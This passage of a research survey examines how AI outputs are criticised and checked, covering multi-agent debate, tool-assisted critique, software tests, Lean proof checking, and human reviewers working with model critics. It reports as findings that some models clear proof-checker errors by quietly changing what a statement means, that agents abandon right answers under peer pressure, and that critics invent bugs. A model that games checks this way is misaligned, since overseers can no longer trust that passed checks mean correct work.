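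These figures do not mean that agents working separately gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the length of the agents' transcripts. A more direct measure is

task-level amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

A single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks on average. Agents working separately completed 37.0%, so their failure rate was 63.0% compared with 53.4% for a single agent, an amplification of about 1.2. Peer debate completed 47.7% and coordinated teams 46.3%, so both failed about as often as a single agent. The results for separate agents are also a poor guide to how a majority vote would perform, because the system joined their outputs together without comparing them.

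Kim and colleagues also measured how often three kinds of error occurred, in percent:

| Error | Single agent | Separate agents | Peer debate | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Exchange and central checking both reduced these errors. The clearest reduction was in omissions of something established earlier, the kind of error that put the customer at the window. The overall success rate did not rise, however, partly because the agents used much of a fixed budget on messages. A coordinator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different sources at the same time. But in a game that required a strict sequence of steps, a coordinator cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%.

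Using larger models may not stop agents from reinforcing each other's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with very little correction, while small ones stayed more independent. It suggests that better models give more persuasive explanations, including for wrong answers. But similarly accurate models can differ greatly in how easily they give in to other agents, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do.

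Testing agents one at a time may help predict where errors will spread. Yu and colleagues measured how individual agents responded to errors in their input and combined the results according to how the agents were connected. Across six team designs, the predictions correlated with the observed spread at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that left out the individual agents. The agency could use such a test to decide where to put a check.

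### Can a better design rescue debate?

Defenders of debate can reply that most of these experiments used copies of one model, which were unlikely to disagree. They propose using different models, having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, assigning agents to argue opposing sides, and weighting votes by confidence.

Mixing different models is the most tested of the proposed remedies for debate. Zhang's group, which proposes it, ran Du's debate method with a random choice between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each turn. These mixed debates averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama. However, the group also found that single step-by-step answers from GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debates.

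Ferreira's group made the missing comparison between debate in mixed teams and a vote by the same models. Across 80 teams of three, debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical agents, so variety makes debate more useful, but it also makes the vote more useful. In a small test by Kim's group, mixed teams using peer debate scored two points higher than teams made up only of the strong model, mostly because of the stronger member, while coordinated mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower.

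Agents first answer privately in Du's procedure and in every comparison with voting above, so these studies do not show how much privacy itself contributes. Recording those first answers takes almost no extra effort and preserves disagreements that discussion can erase. In the booking example, the agency could let its agents debate and still send a clerk the 80 records on which they first disagreed.

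The argument for assigning an agent to find fault is that it then has less reason to agree. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes a planner, an executor and a critic with conflicting aims and the power to veto each other's work. Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. With GPT-4o-mini, this debate did worse than a single step-by-step answer on all nine tests, scoring 51.9% against 72.9% on competition maths. An agent that has to oppose every answer also opposes the right ones. A critic that objects only when it finds a fault might do better, depending on how often it objects to correct answers.

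Assigning personas to agents is a milder way to create disagreement, and the results are mixed. Du's group raised accuracy on academic questions from 71.1% to 74.2% by having agents act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. In Ferreira's experiments, giving small models unusual personas lowered accuracy, and three nearly identical personas lowered it more than three very different ones.

Weighting agents' answers by confidence should help if agents are more confident when they are right, but Du's group found that GPT-3.5 reported high confidence in conflicting answers. One of the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested included a confidence check, and it beat a single step-by-step answer in only about 15% of comparisons. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses varied models and gives different weights to agents that answered independently and agents that reviewed the debate. It scored 54.04%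 on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 52.53% for a simple majority. Those percentages fit a test of 198 questions, which would make the difference three questions.

Training agents to choose whom to listen to looks more promising. The method in *Group Perspective Matters* cut the rate at which correct agents gave in to a wrong majority from 51.4% to 18.3% on competition maths. It also made wrong agents more likely to accept a correct majority, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.0%. The comparison was with ordinary debate, which is a weaker baseline than a vote with the same number of model calls.

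Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate would improve if agents never abandoned a right answer. They used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote. Some of this gain is luck, because an agent that guesses repeatedly and stops when it is right will eventually hit some answers. But the result also shows that agents reach right answers during debate and then abandon them, because they cannot reliably tell which ones to keep.

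Exchange has a clearer purpose when the agents have different information. If only one of the three booking agents has last week's email, in which the customer asked for an aisle seat, it will probably be outvoted on the seat. But it can give the others a good reason to change their answers by passing on that request. If it tells them only that 14A is wrong, they have one more opinion to weigh against their own.

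## What does outside evidence add to a critique?

If one agent passes on the customer's request for an aisle seat, the other agents can check the seat against it. A page with this year's fair dates would let them check the departure date too. Without that page, a model that has only last year's dates could reread the departure date many times and not find the error.

A tool can also do work that a model does unreliably, such as adding up the charges.

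### CRITIC: a search as part of the critique

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built tools into the critique loop. For factual questions it works as follows:

1. The model drafts an answer from memory.
2. A prompt asks what is wrong with the answer, and the model writes a search query to find out.
3. The system runs the query on Google and adds up to 400 characters from the top page to the prompt. The model can then search again.
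4. The model finishes its critique and writes a revised answer. The loop runs for up to three rounds.

In one example, the model was asked who leads the fire service in Hertfordshire, England, and answered Darryl Keen. A search turned up a page describing Keen as chief until July 2021. The model then searched for a successor, found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021, and updated its answer. The test's answer key still listed Keen, so the correction lowered the model's score.

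Gou's group measured what the search contributed by running a control in which the model followed the same prompts but made up the search results from memory. They also tested maths problems, for which the model wrote a short program and the tool ran it. In the control for these problems, the model did not receive the program's output. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Test | First answer | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
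|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Trivia | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Two-step questions | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| School maths | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Simple word problems | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| Maths with tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Search accounts for most of the gain on the factual questions. In maths, running the program added only one or two points to the model's gain without it. Running a program shows whether it crashes and what number it prints, but a program based on a misreading of the problem usually prints a plausible number, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

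The errors on the school maths problems fit this explanation. With the tool, ChatGPT fixed 117 of its 363 wrong programs (32%) and broke 41 of its 956 right ones (4.3%). Fixing 11.3% of the wrong programs would have been enough to offset the ones it broke. ChatGPT fixed 57% of the programs that had printed an unreasonable value, such as a negative quantity, but only 27% of those with a less visible fault in the reasoning.

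The factual comparison could be unfair to the first answers, since the model wrote them without access to Google. Gou's group also tested ReAct, in which the model searches while it works out its answer. ChatGPT averaged 52.5% on the three factual tests without search, 51.6% with ReAct and 59.1% with CRITIC. So access to Google alone does not explain CRITIC's gain. But ReAct is a weak comparison because it did worse than no search, and a better search method might have matched CRITIC.

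### Checking a claim against documents

A document-based check finds a passage that bears on a claim and decides whether the passage supports it. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) checks hospital discharge summaries this way against the patient's records. It first builds a graph that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs and test results. It then splits the summary into sentences and, for each one, retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and their neighbours in the graph. A language model compares the sentence with these entries and grades it as explicitly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

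In one test case, the summary stated that a patient had tuberculosis and had received clarithromycin. The retrieved entries listed pneumonia and azithromycin, so the system graded both claims as contradictions and cited the two entries. A critic without the records might have questioned the choice of drug, but it could not have determined that this patient had pneumonia.

The main test used 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients, with errors that a language model had planted. A 14-billion-parameter model trained for the task found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Before training, the same model found only 43.0%, with similar precision. A critic given the right records can therefore still miss contradictions.

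The precision would probably be much lower in a hospital. The program that planted the errors rewrites 40% of sentences by default, whereas in a study cited by Ye and colleagues, clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in clinical summaries. The trained model had also learned from errors produced by the same program.

A claim that the records merely fail to support is harder to judge than one they contradict. CuraView flagged a true sentence about an intravenous infusion because the treatment had no entry of its own in the procedure records. When the researchers ran the system on 154 sentences by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, it flagged 45 and labeled 38 of those as invented facts. No doctor checked these flags, and some could refer to real treatments that nobody had entered separately.

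*The AI Committee* (Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder, 2025) describes a system that finds and repairs errors in data a model has collected from the web. One agent rates the reliability of the website each entry came from, and another compares the entry with the source page. Fixed rules reject the entry if the page does not support it or the site has a low rating. A repair agent then looks for the correct value, and another agent checks the repair.

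On 303 entries about natural disasters, police misconduct and Covid-tracing apps, the system reached an F1 of 85.1% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 71.0% for a single GPT-5 agent with one long prompt. Part of this lead comes from prompts the researchers had refined on GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5 in every role, the system scored 79.7%, so dividing up the work added about nine points when the model was the same.

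The fact-checking agent, which compares entries with the source page, contributed little to the F1 score. Removing it lowered F1 by 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the repair agent and 28.2 for the agent that puts values into the required format. But without fact-checking, the system recovered 58.3% of repairable entries instead of 77.8%.

When a claim passes a document check, the system has found a passage that agrees with it, as the critic reads it. The passage may be wrong or out of date, and the search may have missed another that contradicts the claim. For example, a page about last year's fair would support a departure on 18 March.

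The critic can also misuse a correct passage. One question in CRITIC was about the home city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers play American football. The model correctly answered Birmingham, and its search confirmed that the conference has its headquarters there. The model then treated the question as being about where the team plays, and changed its answer to Knoxville.

### What does a passed test establish?

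A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. A pass shows only that the two match for that input. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the expected output may itself be wrong.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) measured how many wrong programs get past different checks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, made 900 attempts to repair short Python programs, each with three revisions. When the system accepted the first version that the model declared finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. This fell to 2.4% when programs also had to pass the tests that the model could see. A further set of tests caught the remaining errors, but the attempts covered only 30 tasks, so the true error rate with those tests could still be as high as 9.5%.

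Running a calculation has a similar limit. It can show that the charges in the booking record add up to €375, but not that the bag costs €45. Like the rule-based checks described earlier, it uses the other values in the record without checking them.

### What does a proof checker establish?

A test covers one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks whether every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the formal statement holds in every case it covers, but the statement may still not mean what its author intended.

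*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a theorem about continuous functions on certain sets. The theorem states that there is some point in the set where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. If a translation into Lean swaps the order of "some point" and "every point", it states that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. That is trivially true, because each point's value is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a reader could mistake it for a proof of the real theorem.

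Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistranslations occur in *Beyond Compilation*. They had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A GPT-5.2 agent with search and Lean's error messages produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7% of the 227. People reviewed all 67 valid translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

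One of these statements was that a non-empty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The translation was valid Lean but false, because it omitted this assumption and Lean's mathematics library defines the "inverse" of a matrix without one as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the translation but does not contain the identity.

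Lean's error messages act as a critique, and they nearly tripled the number of translations that judges accepted as faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid translations, of which the judges accepted 45. With only the error messages, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. But valid translations that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. An error message shows that Lean cannot compile a statement, and a model can clear the error by changing what the statement means.

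This gap seems much smaller for newer models. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83.3% for each model. Other models reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and found only 4 real translation errors, so most of the remaining gap came from the judge's mistakes or faulty textbook statements. However, Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

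A formal proof may also have little in common with the written proof it is supposed to check. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) gives the example of a proposition by Euclid for which Lean accepts a proof that uses symmetry and none of Euclid's steps. Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, so its acceptance shows that the proposition is true but not that Euclid's argument is sound. A critic of the written argument would need a formal proof that follows it step by step.

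### ExeCRE: wrong tests for correct programs

When GPT-4 revised its answers to school maths problems, checking them against an answer key protected the correct ones, because revision stopped once an answer matched. Tests can protect correct programs in the same way, but if a model writes the tests, a wrong test can cause a correct program to be revised. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these false alarms on 182 competition programming problems.

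A model can often write a slow, simple program correctly even when it struggles to write a fast one, and the method relies on this. The model writes ten slow programs for each problem, and the system runs them on about 300 random inputs. The system then estimates each program's reliability from how its outputs agree with the others'. If the best program scores at least 0.95 out of 1, the system uses its outputs as the expected outputs for new tests. Otherwise, it uses only the tests that came with the problem.

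A simple vote among the slow programs would be less reliable than the statistical method. Suppose a coupon is valid for purchases of at least €25 with at least three items. Three of seven programs apply the rule correctly, two require more than €25, and two require more than three items. For a purchase of exactly €25 with exactly three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the correct ones. On other inputs, the two kinds of faulty program give different answers, and the statistical method uses this pattern to rate the correct programs higher.

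Dong's group compared ExeCRE with TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the code, and with ConTested, in which a model writes and repairs tests. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Problems with false alarms | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | – | 62.7 |
| TextGrad | 113.2 | 69.9 |
| ConTested | 104.6 | 55.6 |
| ExeCRE | 14.0 | 72.8 |

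TextGrad and ConTested raised false alarms on a similar number of problems, but TextGrad improved the first drafts and ConTested made them worse. A false alarm does no harm if the revised program still works, so their number is a poor measure of harm. ConTested may have been at a disadvantage, because its original version relied on a stronger model or people to repair the tests.

GPT-5.2 may have seen the problems in training, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is too old to have seen them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had false alarms on 50.4 problems with TextGrad and 7.4 with ExeCRE, but the share of problems it solved was only one percentage point higher with ExeCRE (32.5%, compared with 31.5%). ExeCRE also does not eliminate wrong tests. With GPT-5.2, about 11% of the slow programs that ExeCRE chose as a source of expected outputs were wrong.

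### Looping Is Not Reliability: feedback on an earlier version

Feedback can be accurate for an earlier version of a program but not for the current one. Gao and colleagues selected a wrong and a correct program for each of 27 tasks. They gave a model the correct program with one of several reports, and allowed it to return the program unchanged. The outdated report listed the wrong program's failures as if they were the correct program's. For two sizes of Qwen2.5, the table shows how many of the 135 correct programs in each condition the model broke.

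| Report | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 5 | 4 |
| Outdated test results | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Note that no results are available | 0 | 10 |

The larger model broke 25% of the correct programs after an outdated report and 3% after a current one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The outdated content may explain only part of this difference, because neutral text led to half as many broken programs as the outdated report did, and even that gap could be due to chance. The smaller model showed no clear differences.

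One task was to encode text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. The old program had wrongly moved letters 12 places. After reading the outdated report, the smaller model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report's inputs and expected outputs were right, but the failures it listed came from the old program.

Even current results did not clearly help with repair. The larger model fixed 120 of 135 wrong programs with current results and 126 without any results. Repeated revision could also undo a repair. In a separate experiment where the smaller model received current results, 82.0% of programs were correct after one forced revision and 67.3% after two.

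Gao's group proposes attaching a fingerprint of the exact code and tests to every report, so that the system can discard any report that does not match the current program. The group also proposes keeping the last version that passed. In a trial with the smaller model, safeguards that included both measures reduced the number of correct programs the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but the number of wrong programs it fixed also fell, from 100 to 93. All 13 breakages came from three tasks, so the improvement could be due to chance.

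The travel agency could have the same problem. Suppose a flight is booked for 18 March, a critic correctly reports that the customer should leave a week earlier, and one agent changes the date to 11 March. If a second agent then acts on the same report, it will move the flight to 4 March. Attaching the record's version number to the critique would prevent this.

### Errors that no tool settles

Some errors cannot be checked against any document or by any calculation. In another CuraView test case, "chest pain" in the original summary became "severe chest pain", and the system missed the change because the records had no measure of severity to compare it with.

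A tool can score a quality such as offensiveness, but the score may just be another model's estimate. Gou and colleagues used an automatic scoring service to make ChatGPT's text less offensive. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was rated toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. Because the same service supplied both the critiques and the ratings, this is stronger evidence that the text scored better on the service than that people would find it less offensive.

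A tool can reveal an ignored preference only if the customer has stated it. If she had mentioned her bad knee but not the aisle seat, no tool could determine whether she preferred an aisle seat or a window seat with more legroom.

Unsuitable emphasis is even harder to catch, because every statement can be true. An itinerary might open with two paragraphs about the hotel breakfast and mention only in the last line that the customer has to change airports in London. Each sentence would pass a check against the documents, but the customer could still miss her connection.

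## How do people and model critics work together?

A clerk who read that itinerary would probably move the change of airports to the top. But she would not have time to read every itinerary that carefully, and she might overlook a wrong total that a program would catch. Human-augmented critique tries to combine the strengths of people and models. A model can criticise a record and leave the decision to the clerk, or the clerk can criticise it and have a model make the changes. Models can also review every record and pass only the doubtful ones to her.

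### A model criticises and a person decides

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary had to cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The researchers collected human critiques of model-written summaries and trained a model to imitate them. In one example, a summary described the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the story was set in a video game.

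People read summaries and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others received eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who had the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions.

More objections help only if they are valid, so Saunders's group had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers also judged the readers' objections, and accepted 71% as valid with the critiques and 73% without. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39, so people found more real flaws but did not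 get better at rejecting false ones.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, presented CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code. The training had four main steps:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
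2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program.
3. The researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings.
4. CriticGPT learns by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model rates highly.

The contractor knows where the bug is, so they can check whether a critique caught it instead of relying on how convincing the critique sounds.

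McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews. On programs where the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

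In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting reviews covered serious problems more completely than reviews by people alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than reviews by people alone. So people in these teams helped mainly by removing some of the critic's false alarms.

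### More real flaws or fewer false ones

A critic can usually find more real flaws by raising more objections, but more of its objections will then be false. McAleese's group controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest

score = reward model's rating + *w* × number of passages criticised

A larger *w* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more problems. The reward model limits padding by giving low ratings to critiques full of weak complaints. For a given rate of invented problems, people working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than the model could alone at any setting. The researchers did not determine which *w* is best. For the travel agency, that would depend on how long a false alarm takes to check and how much harm a missed wrong date would do.

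CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read its critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques did so for 6% of the answers.

That comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. False complaints may also have persuaded some reviewers. In the other 76%, a reviewer spent time on a complaint that didn't substantially change the rating.

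### Trials at a conference and in clinics

Later trials tested model critics on people's everyday work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, which took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. The team randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback from a language model. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on each selected review, and further copies merged the comments, removed wrong or petty ones and formatted the rest. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

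Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the new one 89% of the time. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of suggestions. The feedback made no significant difference to average scores or to the share of papers accepted, which was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without.

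The trial is better evidence about clarity than about semantic errors. Most of the feedback was requests for more specific comments. The system rarely told reviewers that they had misread the paper, because doing so required certainty and a quoted passage as proof. In one case where it did, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, and the feedback pointed to the paper's results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. The researchers did not measure whether the revised criticisms were more often correct.

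A trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, came closer to measuring correctness (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

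The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and nearly all the workers said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected.

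The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The physician's plan could also be wrong, but there is no sign in the laboratory results that the health workers chose better advice than this comparison suggests.

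Missing information explains part of the result, since the model received only what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck's group gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients after their visits. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Experts rated the assisted clinicians' notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans.

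Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Physicians looked for these errors in the written records.

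In both countries, people who judged the written notes saw the clearest benefit. A critic that reads a note can make it more complete and consistent, and a reader of the same note will see an improvement even if the patient has a different illness from the one it describes.

### A person criticises and a model revises

People improved their drafts on tasks where the models in Tao's study gained nothing from revising, which suggests using a person as the critic. In Atla's *AI agent failures in DA-Code* (2025), GPT-4o worked as an agent on data-science tasks from the DA-Code collection and on customer-service tasks, while a critic commented on its steps. Model critics such as o4-mini, given a generic prompt, brought only marginal gains. Human critics raised the share of completed tasks by nearly 30 percentage points, to as much as 80–90%.

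In one task, the agent had to sort fighters into weight classes and failed to place some of them. A person pointed out that the weights in the data had two decimal places, which the agent's class boundaries did not allow for. The agent had not found this problem itself, but it corrected its own code once told.

However, the evidence is thin. Atla selected tasks with clear instructions and a verified answer, balanced between those the agent usually passed and those it usually failed. It does not report how many tasks it used or whether the human critics had seen the answers. If they had, that accounted for part of their advantage. Atla also sells a tool that identifies agents' errors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such errors can be fixed and that a generic critic is not enough. Adding a list of common error types to the model critic's prompt brought a further gain of close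 to 10%.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used human critics on a larger scale to produce detailed video captions of 200 to 400 words. A model drafts a caption, and an expert writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the caption using the critique, and the expert improves the critique until the revised caption is accurate. Experts who had tried this method found it faster and less tiring than writing captions themselves.

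The researchers used about 15,000 of these critiques, with the captions before and after revision, to train a model. They then damaged the critiques in different ways to find out which qualities mattered. The table shows how often the trained model distinguished the revised caption from the draft, where guessing would score 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Revised caption identified (%) |
|---|---|
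| By experts, checked by a second expert | 89.8 |
| By experts, unchecked | 73.1 |
| Checked, but without the proposed fixes | 67.2 |
| Checked, but with a needed correction removed | 56.6 |
| Checked, but with a false statement added | 47.1 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to the video | 62.0 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5 |

False statements did the most damage of the three deliberate changes, leaving the model doing no better than guessing. The second expert's check added almost 17 points, so even carefully chosen people made mistakes that mattered. Only about 3% of more than 600 applicants had made it through the six exams and month of training. The comparison with Gemini is somewhat unfair because the test captions came from the same experts' critiques, and a model trained on those critiques had more chance to learn the experts' standards.

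With the itinerary, the clerk could write "Put the change of airports first and say how long the transfer takes", and a model could rewrite the text. She would still have to read the new version, because the model might remove something else.

### Passing only the doubtful cases to a person

If models review everything and a person sees only what they flag, the person's workload depends on four numbers:

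records to check per day = *N* × (*e* × recall + (1 − *e*) × false alarm rate)

Here *N* is the number of records per day and *e* is the share that contain an error. Suppose the agency produces 2,000 records a day and 3% are wrong, so 60 are wrong and 1,940 are right. A clerk needs three minutes to check a flagged record. The table compares three settings of the critic, from cautious to sensitive.

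| Recall | False alarm rate | Errors flagged | False alarms | Clerk's hours | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 36 | 19 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 80% | 5% | 48 | 97 | 7.3 | 12 |
| 90% | 15% | 54 | 291 | 17.3 | 6 |

Checking all 2,000 records would take 100 hours, so any of these settings saves a lot of work. But each further error takes longer to find. Moving from the first setting to the second takes about 22 minutes of the clerk's time per additional error flagged, and moving to the third takes 100 minutes. The extra time could be worthwhile for a flight on the wrong day, but probably not for a misspelt street name.

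A better booking model reduces the clerk's workload by much less than it reduces errors. If the error rate falls from 3% to 1%, the critic in the second row flags 16 errors and 99 correct records. The clerk then has 115 records to check, down from 145, but the share of flagged records that contain errors drops from a third to 14%, so she may well start to pay less attention to the flags.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this kind of arrangement on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A model with a search engine checked each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of checks that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online.

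People were more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, judging 71.3% of them correctly compared with the model's 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for just these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct judgments. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

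The main weakness, as with the sampling methods described earlier, is that errors the model makes confidently never reach a person. The model made about 236 errors, and the published figures imply that about 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about.

Disagreement between models is another possible trigger, but it does not reveal errors that all of them share, as in the earlier example of three agents. The agency could estimate how many errors get through by having the clerk also check a small random sample of the records that no model flagged.

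### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

The table of settings assumes the clerk can tell real errors from false alarms. In the second row, if she changed all 145 flagged records, she would fix at most 48 and spoil 97. The agency would end the day with 109 wrong records instead of the 60 it started with. If she accepted about half of the false alarms, she would spoil as many records as she fixed.

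People often follow wrong advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for the least experienced radiologists and 45.5% for the most experienced.

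Help from correct suggestions could explain part of that gap. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations led to lower accuracy than no advice. The article also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of explanations by showing separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checking model's output for the 280 doubtful sentences. People without help correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the model had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. People who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdicts correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the model had got right, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong,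 so the explanations brought no significant gain overall.

People did better with a more limited display that showed only the search results and the quotations the model had selected. They were right about 79.3% of the sentences the model had judged correctly and 64.0% of those it had got wrong. This was the only one of the nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy. Another display, which put two opposing arguments side by side as in a debate, neither misled people nor helped them.

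For the booking, this would mean showing the clerk the date in the record next to the page with this year's fair dates, without the critic's verdict. She could then compare them herself. If the critic had found last year's page instead, she might notice.

A shared critique can also make people's judgements more alike. In a small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who used the same AI-written critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove little, but similar convergence can happen when agents discuss a question before they vote. If people all start from the same list of suspected errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that the list is right.

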